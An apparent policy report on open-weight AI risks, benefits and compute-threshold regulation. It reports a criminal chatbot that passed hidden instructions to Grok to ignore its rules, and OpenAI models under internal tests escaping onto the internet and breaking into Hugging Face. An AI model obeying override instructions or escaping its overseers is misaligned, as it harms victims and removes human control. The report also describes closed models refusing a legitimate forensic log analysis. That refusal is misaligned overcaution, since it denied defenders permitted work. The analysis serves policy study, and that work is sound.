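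The most popular one is Artex, which a Chinese engineer published in July 2026. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals were using it by August. Attackers used it to steal the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, they compromised a backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. In some attacks, they got privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The FBI also warns that Artex lets people with little technical skill carry out complex attacks on several targets at once.

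Artex has no built-in AI model, so users connect it to one of their choice, including closed models such as Claude and GPT. On the attackers' systems that investigators examined, Chinese models were the most common. DeepSeek's Flash models were used most because they were capable and cheap, and their output showed no sign of reluctance when the user described the job as a penetration test. These attackers could therefore use the model as DeepSeek had released it, without fine-tuning it to remove refusals.

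It is less clear where the attackers ran the model. The FBI describes Artex as connecting to outside providers, which suggests many attackers paid for hosted copies instead of running their own. If so, those providers could have looked for suspicious activity and cut the attackers off, even though the model was open.

These attacks are faster and cheaper than before, but no more sophisticated. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the incidents it had seen. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. Some of those people work for governments, so individuals and small groups are not responsible for all of this harm.

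Artex's developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but this achieved very little because other people had already copied it. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control pages visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the pages belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

### Criminal chatbots

Criminals also sell chatbots that supposedly have no rules. In 2023 the security company SlashNext tested WormGPT, which it found on a criminal forum, and got it to write a persuasive email asking an employee to pay a fake invoice. The seller said WormGPT was a modified version of GPT-J, a small open-weight model, with extra training on data about malicious software.

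Several later products were simpler. In 2025 Cato Networks, another security company, examined two chatbots that criminals were selling under the WormGPT name. One passed its customers' messages to Grok, along with hidden instructions to ignore Grok's usual rules. The other was based on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The first seller was misusing a hosted service, so Grok's owner could in principle have found and closed the account.

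An advertisement for a criminal AI model is poor evidence that someone has modified a model, and even weaker evidence that the product has harmed anyone. Sellers have good reason to claim they trained a secret model, since customers would pay less for instructions they could write themselves. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues looked at dark-web advertisements for automated hacking tools and could not tell whether the tools used open models.

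### Biology

Researchers estimate the danger with uplift studies. They give one group an AI model and internet access, give another group only internet access, and compare how well the groups do at the same task.

Kapoor and colleagues cite two such studies from early 2024, neither of which found a significant effect. In one, from the research institute RAND, small teams playing attackers planned a biological attack. Judges did not find the plans of teams with a language model significantly more workable than those of teams without one. In the other, OpenAI tested 100 biologists and students on questions about creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance.

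Later models helped people more in written tests. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on a test in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together require skills an attacker would need. About 5% of those with AI models and 7% of those without completed the main sequence. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

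These results are consistent if language models help more with knowledge than with manual skill. However, the participants used leading closed models from mid-2025, and the best downloadable models have probably overtaken those since. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to what a beginner could have done with an open model in early 2026, but a worse guide to what a beginner could do now.

Specialised biological models, which predict or design proteins and genes, raise a separate concern because university groups have built many of them from scratch. The International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that 23% of the leading biological AI tools have high potential for misuse and that most of those are fully open source. Of 375 tools surveyed, only 3% had any safeguards. These ratings describe what a skilled person might do with a tool, not documented cases of misuse.

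### Terrorism

Evidence on terrorism is mostly about what might happen. UNIDIR, the UN institute that published Lopez Conte's warning about malicious groups, had set out in 2025 to map how such groups could get AI capabilities (*Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Another UN report, summarised by Business Standard, suggested that extremists could use fake accounts run by AI to spread propaganda and make recruits feel that they had found like-minded friends. It asked for tighter regulation of open-source AI platforms.

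At least one violent attacker has consulted a chatbot. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. He misused a hosted service, so rules on open-weight models would not have affected the case.

### The marginal-risk framework

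OpenAI's reply raises the question of how much worse the model made things, which applies to all of these cases. Kapoor and colleagues call this the marginal risk and propose six steps for assessing it. They applied the steps to software that finds security flaws automatically, and judged the marginal risk from open models to be low. The list below applies the same steps to Artex, using the evidence from 2026.

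1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here, a small criminal group with little skill connects Artex to a DeepSeek model and searches company websites for known weaknesses.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Attackers already had free tools that automated part of this work. They also had a built-in advantage, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender has to fix them all.
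3. Establish the existing defences. Companies install security updates, put several layers of protection around important systems and pay outsiders to report flaws. The NCSC thinks such measures would stop nearly everything it has seen.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in 2024. The NCSC now credits agentic frameworks with searching faster and more thoroughly than a human attacker, at low cost.
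5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt. They can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and the attacks are noisy enough to detect. But an NCSC technology chief expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The 2024 assessment assumed that better models would not shift the balance between attack and defence, which now looks doubtful.

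By these steps, the marginal risk has risen since 2024, from low to at least moderate for companies with weak security. This estimate compares the present with a world without AI. Kapoor and colleagues also allow a comparison with closed models, which shows less added risk from open models because Artex also works with Claude and GPT, and criminals can buy resold access to hosted models. Without open models, criminals would face higher costs and account bans, but many would continue.

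Applying the framework to sexual images, however, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk even in 2024, because open models let unskilled people make such pictures of a chosen victim and the better defences were hard to apply. Many image generators run on an ordinary laptop, so nobody can realistically withdraw them, but removing adapters made for abuse is more practical.

Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has foreseen. Six of the seven earlier studies they reviewed skipped or only partly completed some of its steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not compare open models systematically with what was already available.

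### How small increases add up

Critics object that a developer can use marginal risk to justify almost any release. Suppose each new model makes a certain kind of attack 5% more likely than it was before that release. Each developer can call its contribution small, but after ten releases the attack is 63% more likely (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to slowly boiling a frog and warns that total risk could rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

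The release of gpt-oss, which OpenAI justified partly on these grounds, shows how this could happen. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks, without publishing comparable tests. Each model then became part of the baseline for the next.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* accepts marginal risk as a generally sensible idea but doubts that matching a competitor leaves total risk unchanged. Some harms grow with the number of users, and two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives.

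Defenders of the method can reply that the problem is the moving baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available, and recommends that they state which. If everyone measured from a fixed starting point, such as the technology of 2023, the tenth developer in the example would have to report a 63% increase instead of 5%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes this approach, first estimating the risk without language models from past incidents and expert advice, and then estimating what the models add.

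Developers should also report the increase in absolute terms. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A fixed baseline solves the arithmetic, but the tenth developer can still truthfully say that withholding its model would reduce the risk by very little, because nine others are already on people's computers. Comparing a model with its competitors is a fair way to judge that developer's decision, but a government setting rules for every developer needs to know the total risk from all their models.

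### What missing evidence can show

No biological attack that killed large numbers of people has been linked to an open model. Such an attack would be hard to hide, so this suggests that the models of the past few years did not make such attacks easy. But these attacks were already very rare, so a model could have doubled the chance of one without any visible effect yet. The lack of public cases is even weaker evidence about failed attempts, which police may keep secret or never discover.

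A lack of reported cyberattacks is informative only after a delay, even though victims often notice an intrusion and Artex's attacks are noisy. When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November 2026, experts had not observed a rise in attacks to match the growing number of newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a rise that had begun in September. Even when investigators find an attack, they may not learn which model the attacker used unless they get into the attacker's own system.

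Detection is worst for private abuse. A person who makes sexual images on a home computer and never shares them leaves nothing for the IWF to find. Fraud is also hard to trace to models, because a scam email written by a model looks like one written by a person. A low count of either is therefore weak evidence that little is happening.

The table groups the main cases by what the offender did and shows who might have been able to stop each one once the model existed.

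| Case | What the offender did | Who might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes made with shared adapters | One person modified a model and others used it | The site that hosted the adapter |
| Grok's undressed photographs | Misused a hosted service | Grok's owner |
| AI images of child abuse | Used modified models and ready-made apps, in unknown proportions | Hosting sites and app operators |
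| Artex attacks | Mostly used models as released | The provider, if the model was hosted |
| Attacks through resold access | Misused a hosted service | The company that ran the model |
| The original WormGPT | Modified GPT-J, according to the seller | The forum that carried the advertisement |
| Las Vegas explosion | Asked a hosted chatbot for information | OpenAI |

WormGPT, which was reportedly built on GPT-J, is the closest case to harm from a model that a small actor pre-trained. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, trained GPT-J in 2021 on chips that Google lent it. The model has 6 billion parameters and was trained on about 400 billion tokens, which took an estimated 1.4×10²² FLOP and would cost about $27,000 at today's prices. But EleutherAI did not build GPT-J for crime, and SlashNext offered a sample email as evidence without identifying a victim, so it would be a stretch to call this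 serious harm from a small actor's own model.

Offenders have had little reason to pre-train their own model. They can use a DeepSeek model to help break into a company, or adapt an existing image generator in minutes to make abusive pictures. Pre-training would cost far more and almost certainly produce a worse model. Biology is the most likely exception, because a useful model of genes or proteins can be small and cheap to train, and the published ones may have been trained without the data an attacker would want.

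## What do small and open developers contribute?

The benefits of open AI, like the harms, come mostly from models that large companies trained and gave away. Researchers study these models, start-ups build products on them and hosting companies compete to run them cheaply. Small developers' own models matter most where large companies have little reason to train one, such as for a language with few speakers. A rule against releasing weights would therefore probably remove far more of the benefits than a rule that only stopped small groups from training models from scratch.

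### Research that needs the weights

A researcher who can only send questions to a model can see its answers but has little way to find out why it gave them. To measure how much this matters, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned well-known open models and found 258 that needed access to the weights. Of the eight ways researchers used models, five were impossible without the weights, including compressing a model, merging it with another and continuing its pre-training. Two more, fine-tuning a model and examining its internals, were possible through some companies' interfaces, but only in a limited form. The last was asking the model questions, which was almost all that researchers did in a separate sample of 137 papers on closed models.

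These counts don't show what share of all AI research needs weights, because the sample was built around open models. But *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings from conference papers, also found almost no results for closed models that came from experiments that change something and measure the effect. Interpretability researchers, who study how models reach their answers, rely heavily on such experiments, as do people who test safeguards. Some safety questions require training a new model. For example, O'Brien and colleagues had to pre-train several models themselves to find out whether filtering the training data works.

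Closed models also make results hard to repeat. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can check the result. A hosted chatbot also combines a language model with hidden instructions, filters and search tools, and an outsider cannot tell which of them produced a given answer. Downloading the weights solves both problems, but finding out where a behaviour came from can also require the training data, which most companies do not publish, though projects such as Marin do.

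Scientists now use open-weight models widely. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles and identified about 157,000 papers that used language models in research. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, 87% included at least one open-weight family.

Most of the recent growth came from Chinese models, while use of Meta's Llama and France's Mistral fell. Researchers at Chinese institutions had more than twice the odds of choosing an open-weight model. Dunivin concludes that this is not a general turn towards open science. Many scientists may simply be choosing a good, cheap model they know. They would still lose it if its developer stopped publishing weights.

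### Keeping data in-house

A hospital, law firm or security team may be unable to send its data to an outside company. In one such case, which became famous in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). Hugging Face's staff then had to work out what the models had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions.

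When Hugging Face investigated an attack on its systems, it first tried to analyze the log with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally take days, according to 华卫 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？*. None of the passwords in the log left the company's systems.

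The main account of this investigation, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), comes from an interested party, since the company's business depends on people sharing open models. Some retellings also exaggerate the Chinese model's role. Hugging Face's own monitoring system first raised the alarm, but Perrigo wrote that the company could detect the intrusion only with the Chinese model. Closed providers could prevent similar refusals by loosening restrictions for verified defenders, though the defenders would still have to send their logs to someone else.

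*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that a security team running a model privately saves the provider's fees but takes on the costs of chips, engineers and checking. If a cheaper model raises more false alarms, the whole job can cost more.

### Languages and specialities

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists support for neglected languages and specialised professional tasks among the benefits of open weights. It gives no figures, and one of its two authors is Z.ai, which develops the open GLM models.

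However, real projects support the claim. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh. By the formula used earlier, training the 70-billion-parameter version took about 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP, or $12 million of H100 time, so it needed a public supercomputer. Sarvam-1, the Indian start-up's model, covers ten Indian languages and would cost only about $91,000 to train today. MarinDNA suggests that a small team can also compete in a scientific speciality.

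A model can cover a language without being good at it. Fine-tuning a large Chinese or American model may produce a better result and cost less than training one from scratch. Training from scratch makes most sense when existing models split a language's words into too many tokens, or when developers want to control the training data.

### Price competition

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Taboga (2026) explains in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that because the weights were public, the cost of renting chips limited the price. If DeepSeek charged too much, any company with enough chips could offer the same model for less.

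Open weights don't guarantee large savings. Kimi K3 cost half as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used more tokens, so running it through a standard set of tests was only 29% cheaper. It was also about half as fast.

Even so, many customers have switched to other models. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 64% of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Traffic to those closed models still grew nearly 40-fold because the whole market grew. Changing models on OpenRouter is unusually easy, so the shift elsewhere is probably smaller.

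According to MIT Sloan, the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated that customers could save about $25 billion a year by moving work to suitable open models, which were 87% cheaper to run. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. The estimate assumes that customers care only about price and test scores. Taboga argues that they also pay for reliability, support and a supplier they can hold to a contract. Closed models also still tend to get the best results. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that open models offered the best value at low and medium cost on a set of difficult science questions, while closed models made the fewest errors.

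There is little direct evidence on the wider economic benefit of small and open developers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found few studies of it, so it inferred a likely benefit from research on open-source software and open science.

### Who has to trust whom?

The political case for open AI starts from the cost of frontier training, which only a few companies and states can afford. Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that everyone else would have to accept those organisations' decisions. If most schools used AI tutors built on the same few models, the developers of those models would influence how a generation thinks about contested questions, and nobody outside could check how they had trained the models to answer. Similarly, other governments would set the rules for the models that smaller countries depended on.

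On this view, limiting who may train capable models would make the problem worse, because the public would have no alternative if the approved developers raised prices, served one government's interests or behaved badly. People can make this argument without believing that today's laboratories are malicious, as long as they doubt that every future owner and government will be trustworthy.

Long proposes training models on pooled computers and giving the contributors a share of the ownership. Long founded Pluralis Research, which develops this technology, and so has a financial interest in the argument. Long's *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) describes the company's goal as a publicly owned competitor to the "emerging oligopoly" of AI developers.

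Long's diagnosis is more convincing than his solution. In his design nobody can extract the whole model from the network, because people with their own copy would have no reason to pay the contributors. Unlike users of Kimi or Qwen, someone who stopped trusting the network could not leave with a copy. Contributors with more chips would also have more influence. Long himself says the greatest long-term risk of the approach is that such a model would be difficult to switch off.

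Long also predicted that companies would stop giving away expensive models because they could not recover the cost. Two years later, companies are giving away much stronger ones. Taboga suggests that they can make money from the hosting, tools and support around a free model, as companies did with Linux. But Long could still be right about a company that took the lead, since it would have more to lose by giving away its best model.

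Open weights spread power less widely than their supporters sometimes imply. Users who download a model have a copy that no company can withdraw or reprice, but they have no say over the next version. According to Perrigo, Axios reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models, which would cut many users off from their main source of new weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* credits open models with reducing single points of failure, but they do so only if people use a variety of them. If thousands of products share one base model, they can share its flaws, and its developer cannot force anyone to install a correction.

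### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The main objection to wide access is that it also helps attackers. Supporters reply that it helps defenders more, and in July 2026 dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to develop open AI for cyber defence. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, so it has a commercial interest in their spread. Anthropic, which sells closed models and has the opposite interest, did not join. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open weights but asked for government tests of every model above a certain capability level.

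Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, makes a good case that AI may help cyber defenders more than attackers. Defenders outnumber attackers, own more chips and can check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation, so they may have less to gain from AI. Saxe adds that the outcome depends on who adopts the technology fastest.

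*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) offers some theoretical support for openness. It models a race between well-meaning and malicious people to find a flaw in a system, and the well-meaning people are more likely to win if the system is open than if it is closed. But the model assumes that examining an open system costs nothing, and it addresses the openness of the system under attack, not whether attackers should have open AI models.

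*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) asked AI agents to attack and to repair software with flaws that were not public. Attack scores were higher than repair scores in three of the five test environments and lower in the other two. The table gives the results for five of the seven agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Weights | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.60 | 0.22 |
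| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 0.52 | 0.13 |

GLM-5.3, an open model, was the best of the seven models at repairs and nearly the best at attacks, so it gave both attackers and defenders some of the strongest help available. The attack and repair scores use different criteria, so it is safer to compare models with each other than to compare attack with repair. Each score also rests on ten or fewer combinations of environment and information.

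*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that after a flaw is repaired during a test, people still have to check the repair, distribute it and install it before it protects anyone. Attackers also have other work to do, such as choosing targets and avoiding detection, but they don't need their victims' cooperation. In July 2026 the White House announced a clearinghouse to pass AI-discovered flaws to the organisations that need to fix them.

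This system came under pressure in October, when a wave of serious flaws became public. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October" as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert also thought reports of overworked emergency responders might show the system working, since more people were trying to repair the internet. A newly disclosed flaw is good news if companies fix it before criminals use it.

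Early evidence suggests that AI helps attackers more than defenders in the short term. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a poll in which experts leaned towards this view, and the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks on British organisations also supports it. Since ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of those attacks, the organisations most at risk are those slow to install updates. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that AI agents could give these organisations security tests they cannot currently afford, but judges that the agents have mainly helped attackers so far.

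None of this shows that closing the weights would give defenders the advantage. Claude Opus 5, a closed model, had the highest attack score in the test, and criminals already use closed models when they can get access. Restrictions would help most if they delayed attackers long enough for slow organisations to catch up.

### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think governments should put much more effort into that catching up. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a policy that relies on keeping such models away from dangerous people, or on making every model well behaved, would eventually fail. They call for a broad set of defences and describe resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected of them.

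Defenses against hacking could include automatic updates, reliable backups and money for hospitals to replace old software. Defenses against biological attacks could include checking orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks earlier. These measures work whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or no AI at all, and they don't require anyone to identify every small developer.

The three researchers also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than technology. This supports their view that AI will transform society gradually, but it is a problem for their defence policy, because hospitals and water companies are slow to change. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases despite doing well in its developer's own tests. Careful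 defenders have good reason to test new tools before trusting them, while a criminal can use one without testing it first.

Resilience is also a poor answer to some harms. No software update can help a person whose classmates have made sexual images of them, so removing the adapters and apps used to make such images still matters even if society becomes much better at coping with cyberattacks.

### What compliance costs a small team

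Many legal duties cost organisations about the same regardless of size, because someone has to read the law, write the documents and answer the regulator. One full-time compliance officer would be 20% of a five-person team but 0.02% of a laboratory with 5,000 staff.

A study for the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Act requires these written procedures from providers of high-risk products, such as software for screening job applicants. Model developers have different duties, so these figures only indicate the possible scale of their costs.

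If each employee costs €100,000 a year, a five-person team spends €500,000 on staff. Setting up and maintaining such a system would add 53% to 80% to that in the first year. The same system would add less than 0.1% to the staff costs of the 5,000-person laboratory, and less than 1% even if it cost ten times as much. The final Act lets companies with fewer than ten staff meet some of these requirements in a simplified way. A rule that applied only to very large training runs would cost most small teams almost nothing.

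Safety testing could be a bigger expense than paperwork. O'Brien and colleagues' specialist material cost more than $200,000, far more than most fine-tuning projects spend on computing. But a public institute could pay for such materials once and use them to test many developers' models. The British and American institutes already have the staff to do this, as their pre-release tests of Kimi K3 showed.

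## Which developers do compute thresholds reach?

How much of this cost a small team bears depends mainly on how much compute it used. The main laws on AI models impose most of their duties above a compute threshold, and almost every small developer is below those thresholds.

A compute threshold lets regulators decide with little effort which models deserve a closer look. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They could not test even a small fraction of the nearly two million models on Hugging Face, but they could examine the few dozen that took the most compute to train.

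*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives another reason to look at compute before training. As compute grows, a model's prediction errors fall smoothly, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely add or subtract until performance jumped at about 2×10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring answers only as right or wrong, but the Institute replies that whether an answer is right is often what matters. If a large training run can produce a dangerous ability that nobody predicted, a regulator has good reason to want to know about the run before anyone can test the model.

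Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer estimates total training compute before the main pre-training run, either from the number of chips and hours or from the size of the model and its data. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30%. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. An outsider could later check the figure against the chip-hours on a compute provider's bills.

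### The rules and their status

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Exemptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the weights | None for open models, but a developer can contest the label | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ (indicative) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Open-source models need no technical documentation | Same dates; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
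| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish basic facts about the model and report safety incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | Developers with revenue of $500 million or less need no framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents | Developers below a similar revenue line | Signed in December 2025; applies from January 2027 |
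| US executive order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans and safety test results | – | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the package postponed the rules for high-risk products and extended small companies' exemptions to somewhat larger companies. But the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the official text as of 27 July, still has the 10²⁵ threshold. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

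New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That October, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compared the bill with California's law and found New York's liability standard narrower, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

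Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. California has continued to review its law. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited comments on the law's definitions until June 2026, and the department must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027. If a federal law sets its own definition, the department must align its recommendations with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

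### Where small actors fall

The EU's lower threshold is 10²³ FLOP, which costs about $190,000 by the earlier cost ladder, so small developers can reach it. Agora's pooled model and Sarvam-1 are below this threshold. Marin's Snowball is just above it, while Covenant-72B and Marin's 535-billion-parameter model are well above. None of these models is close to the EU's higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

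The lower threshold is only a guide. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, whereas an unusually capable model below 10²³ might. Developers who publish a model under a free licence still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but they don't have to write technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. A licence does not qualify for this exemption if it bans commercial use or requires very popular services to buy a separate licence.

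Under the guidelines, the developer of a pooled model is usually the project's coordinator, though in some cases it could be the whole group. For Covenant-72B, it would presumably be Covenant AI rather than the 70 or more participants.

The Commission first proposed a threshold below 10²³. It raised the figure because the example models below that level came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it did not consider those models typical of the ones the law should cover. Even so, the Institute for Law & AI found that the number of models above 10²³ had grown from two in 2017 to more than 200 when it wrote its article.

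### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties, so the European Commission supplied a rule of thumb. Under that rule, the modifier becomes the "provider" of the modified model, the Act's term for the responsible developer, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

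For DeepSeek-V3, with the parameter and token counts given earlier, the calculation is:

original training ≈ 6 × (3.7×10¹⁰) × (1.48×10¹³) ≈ 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP

trigger ≈ 3.3×10²⁴ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.1×10²⁴ FLOP

time needed ≈ 1.1×10²⁴ ÷ (1.44×10¹⁸) ≈ 760,000 H100-hours

That would take 1,000 H100s about a month at 40% of full speed, and would cost $2.1 million at the earlier price of $2.74 per H100-hour. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on a billion tokens takes 2.2×10²⁰ FLOP, or 154 H100-hours, and costs about $420. A developer could do this more than 4,900 times before reaching the trigger.

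Of the small actors' fine-tunes described so far, only INTELLECT-3 might have reached the trigger. Its base model took about 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the trigger was about 5.7×10²³ FLOP, and Prime Intellect added at most 1.1×10²⁴. Much less of that may count, because for a model without systemic risk the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. Even if Prime Intellect exceeded the trigger, its duties would cover only its own changes and the data it used for them.

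The Commission made the trigger relative because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated people who modify large models more harshly. But the relative rule gives the most freedom to people who modify the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, so its training passed 10²⁵ FLOP if it used more than 16 trillion tokens, which it very probably did. In that case, a modifier could add at least 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, worth $6.3 million, without becoming its provider.

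Some developers don't publish enough information for anyone to estimate their training compute. In that case, the modifier instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10²² for any other. The smaller amount of compute costs only about $63,000. A start-up that modifies a mid-sized model may face a much stricter limit because the original developer didn't disclose its compute.

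The rule also does little to cover successive modifications by different groups. If four unrelated groups each add 30% of the original compute to the same model, its total compute more than doubles, but no group exceeds a third.

A more basic problem is that compute is a poor measure of what a modification does, since removing a model's refusals takes very little compute. The guidelines leave some room to deal with this, because their underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional cases, when they exceed one third. The Commission would probably not pursue a hobbyist over a $100 fine-tune.

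The original developer seems to remain responsible for small modifications. Part of the guidelines' justification for the trigger is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of refusals. On that reading, a developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk ought to run tests like the worst-case ones OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

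### How California adds up compute

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company therefore can't avoid the law by using 6×10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and another 6×10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning.

But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the Act defines as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model. The natural reading is that a person's own compute has to reach 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $190 million. On that reading, someone who spends $1,000 fine-tuning a frontier model is not a frontier developer.

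Under the two definitions, a frontier model can have no frontier developer. Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 9.9×10²⁵ FLOP and a start-up modifies it using another 2×10²⁴. The total is 1.01×10²⁶, so the modified model is a frontier model. But the company stopped below the threshold and the start-up supplied only 2% of the compute, so neither is a frontier developer. A court could decide that the start-up's total includes the compute it inherited, but the words "the person has used" make that reading difficult.

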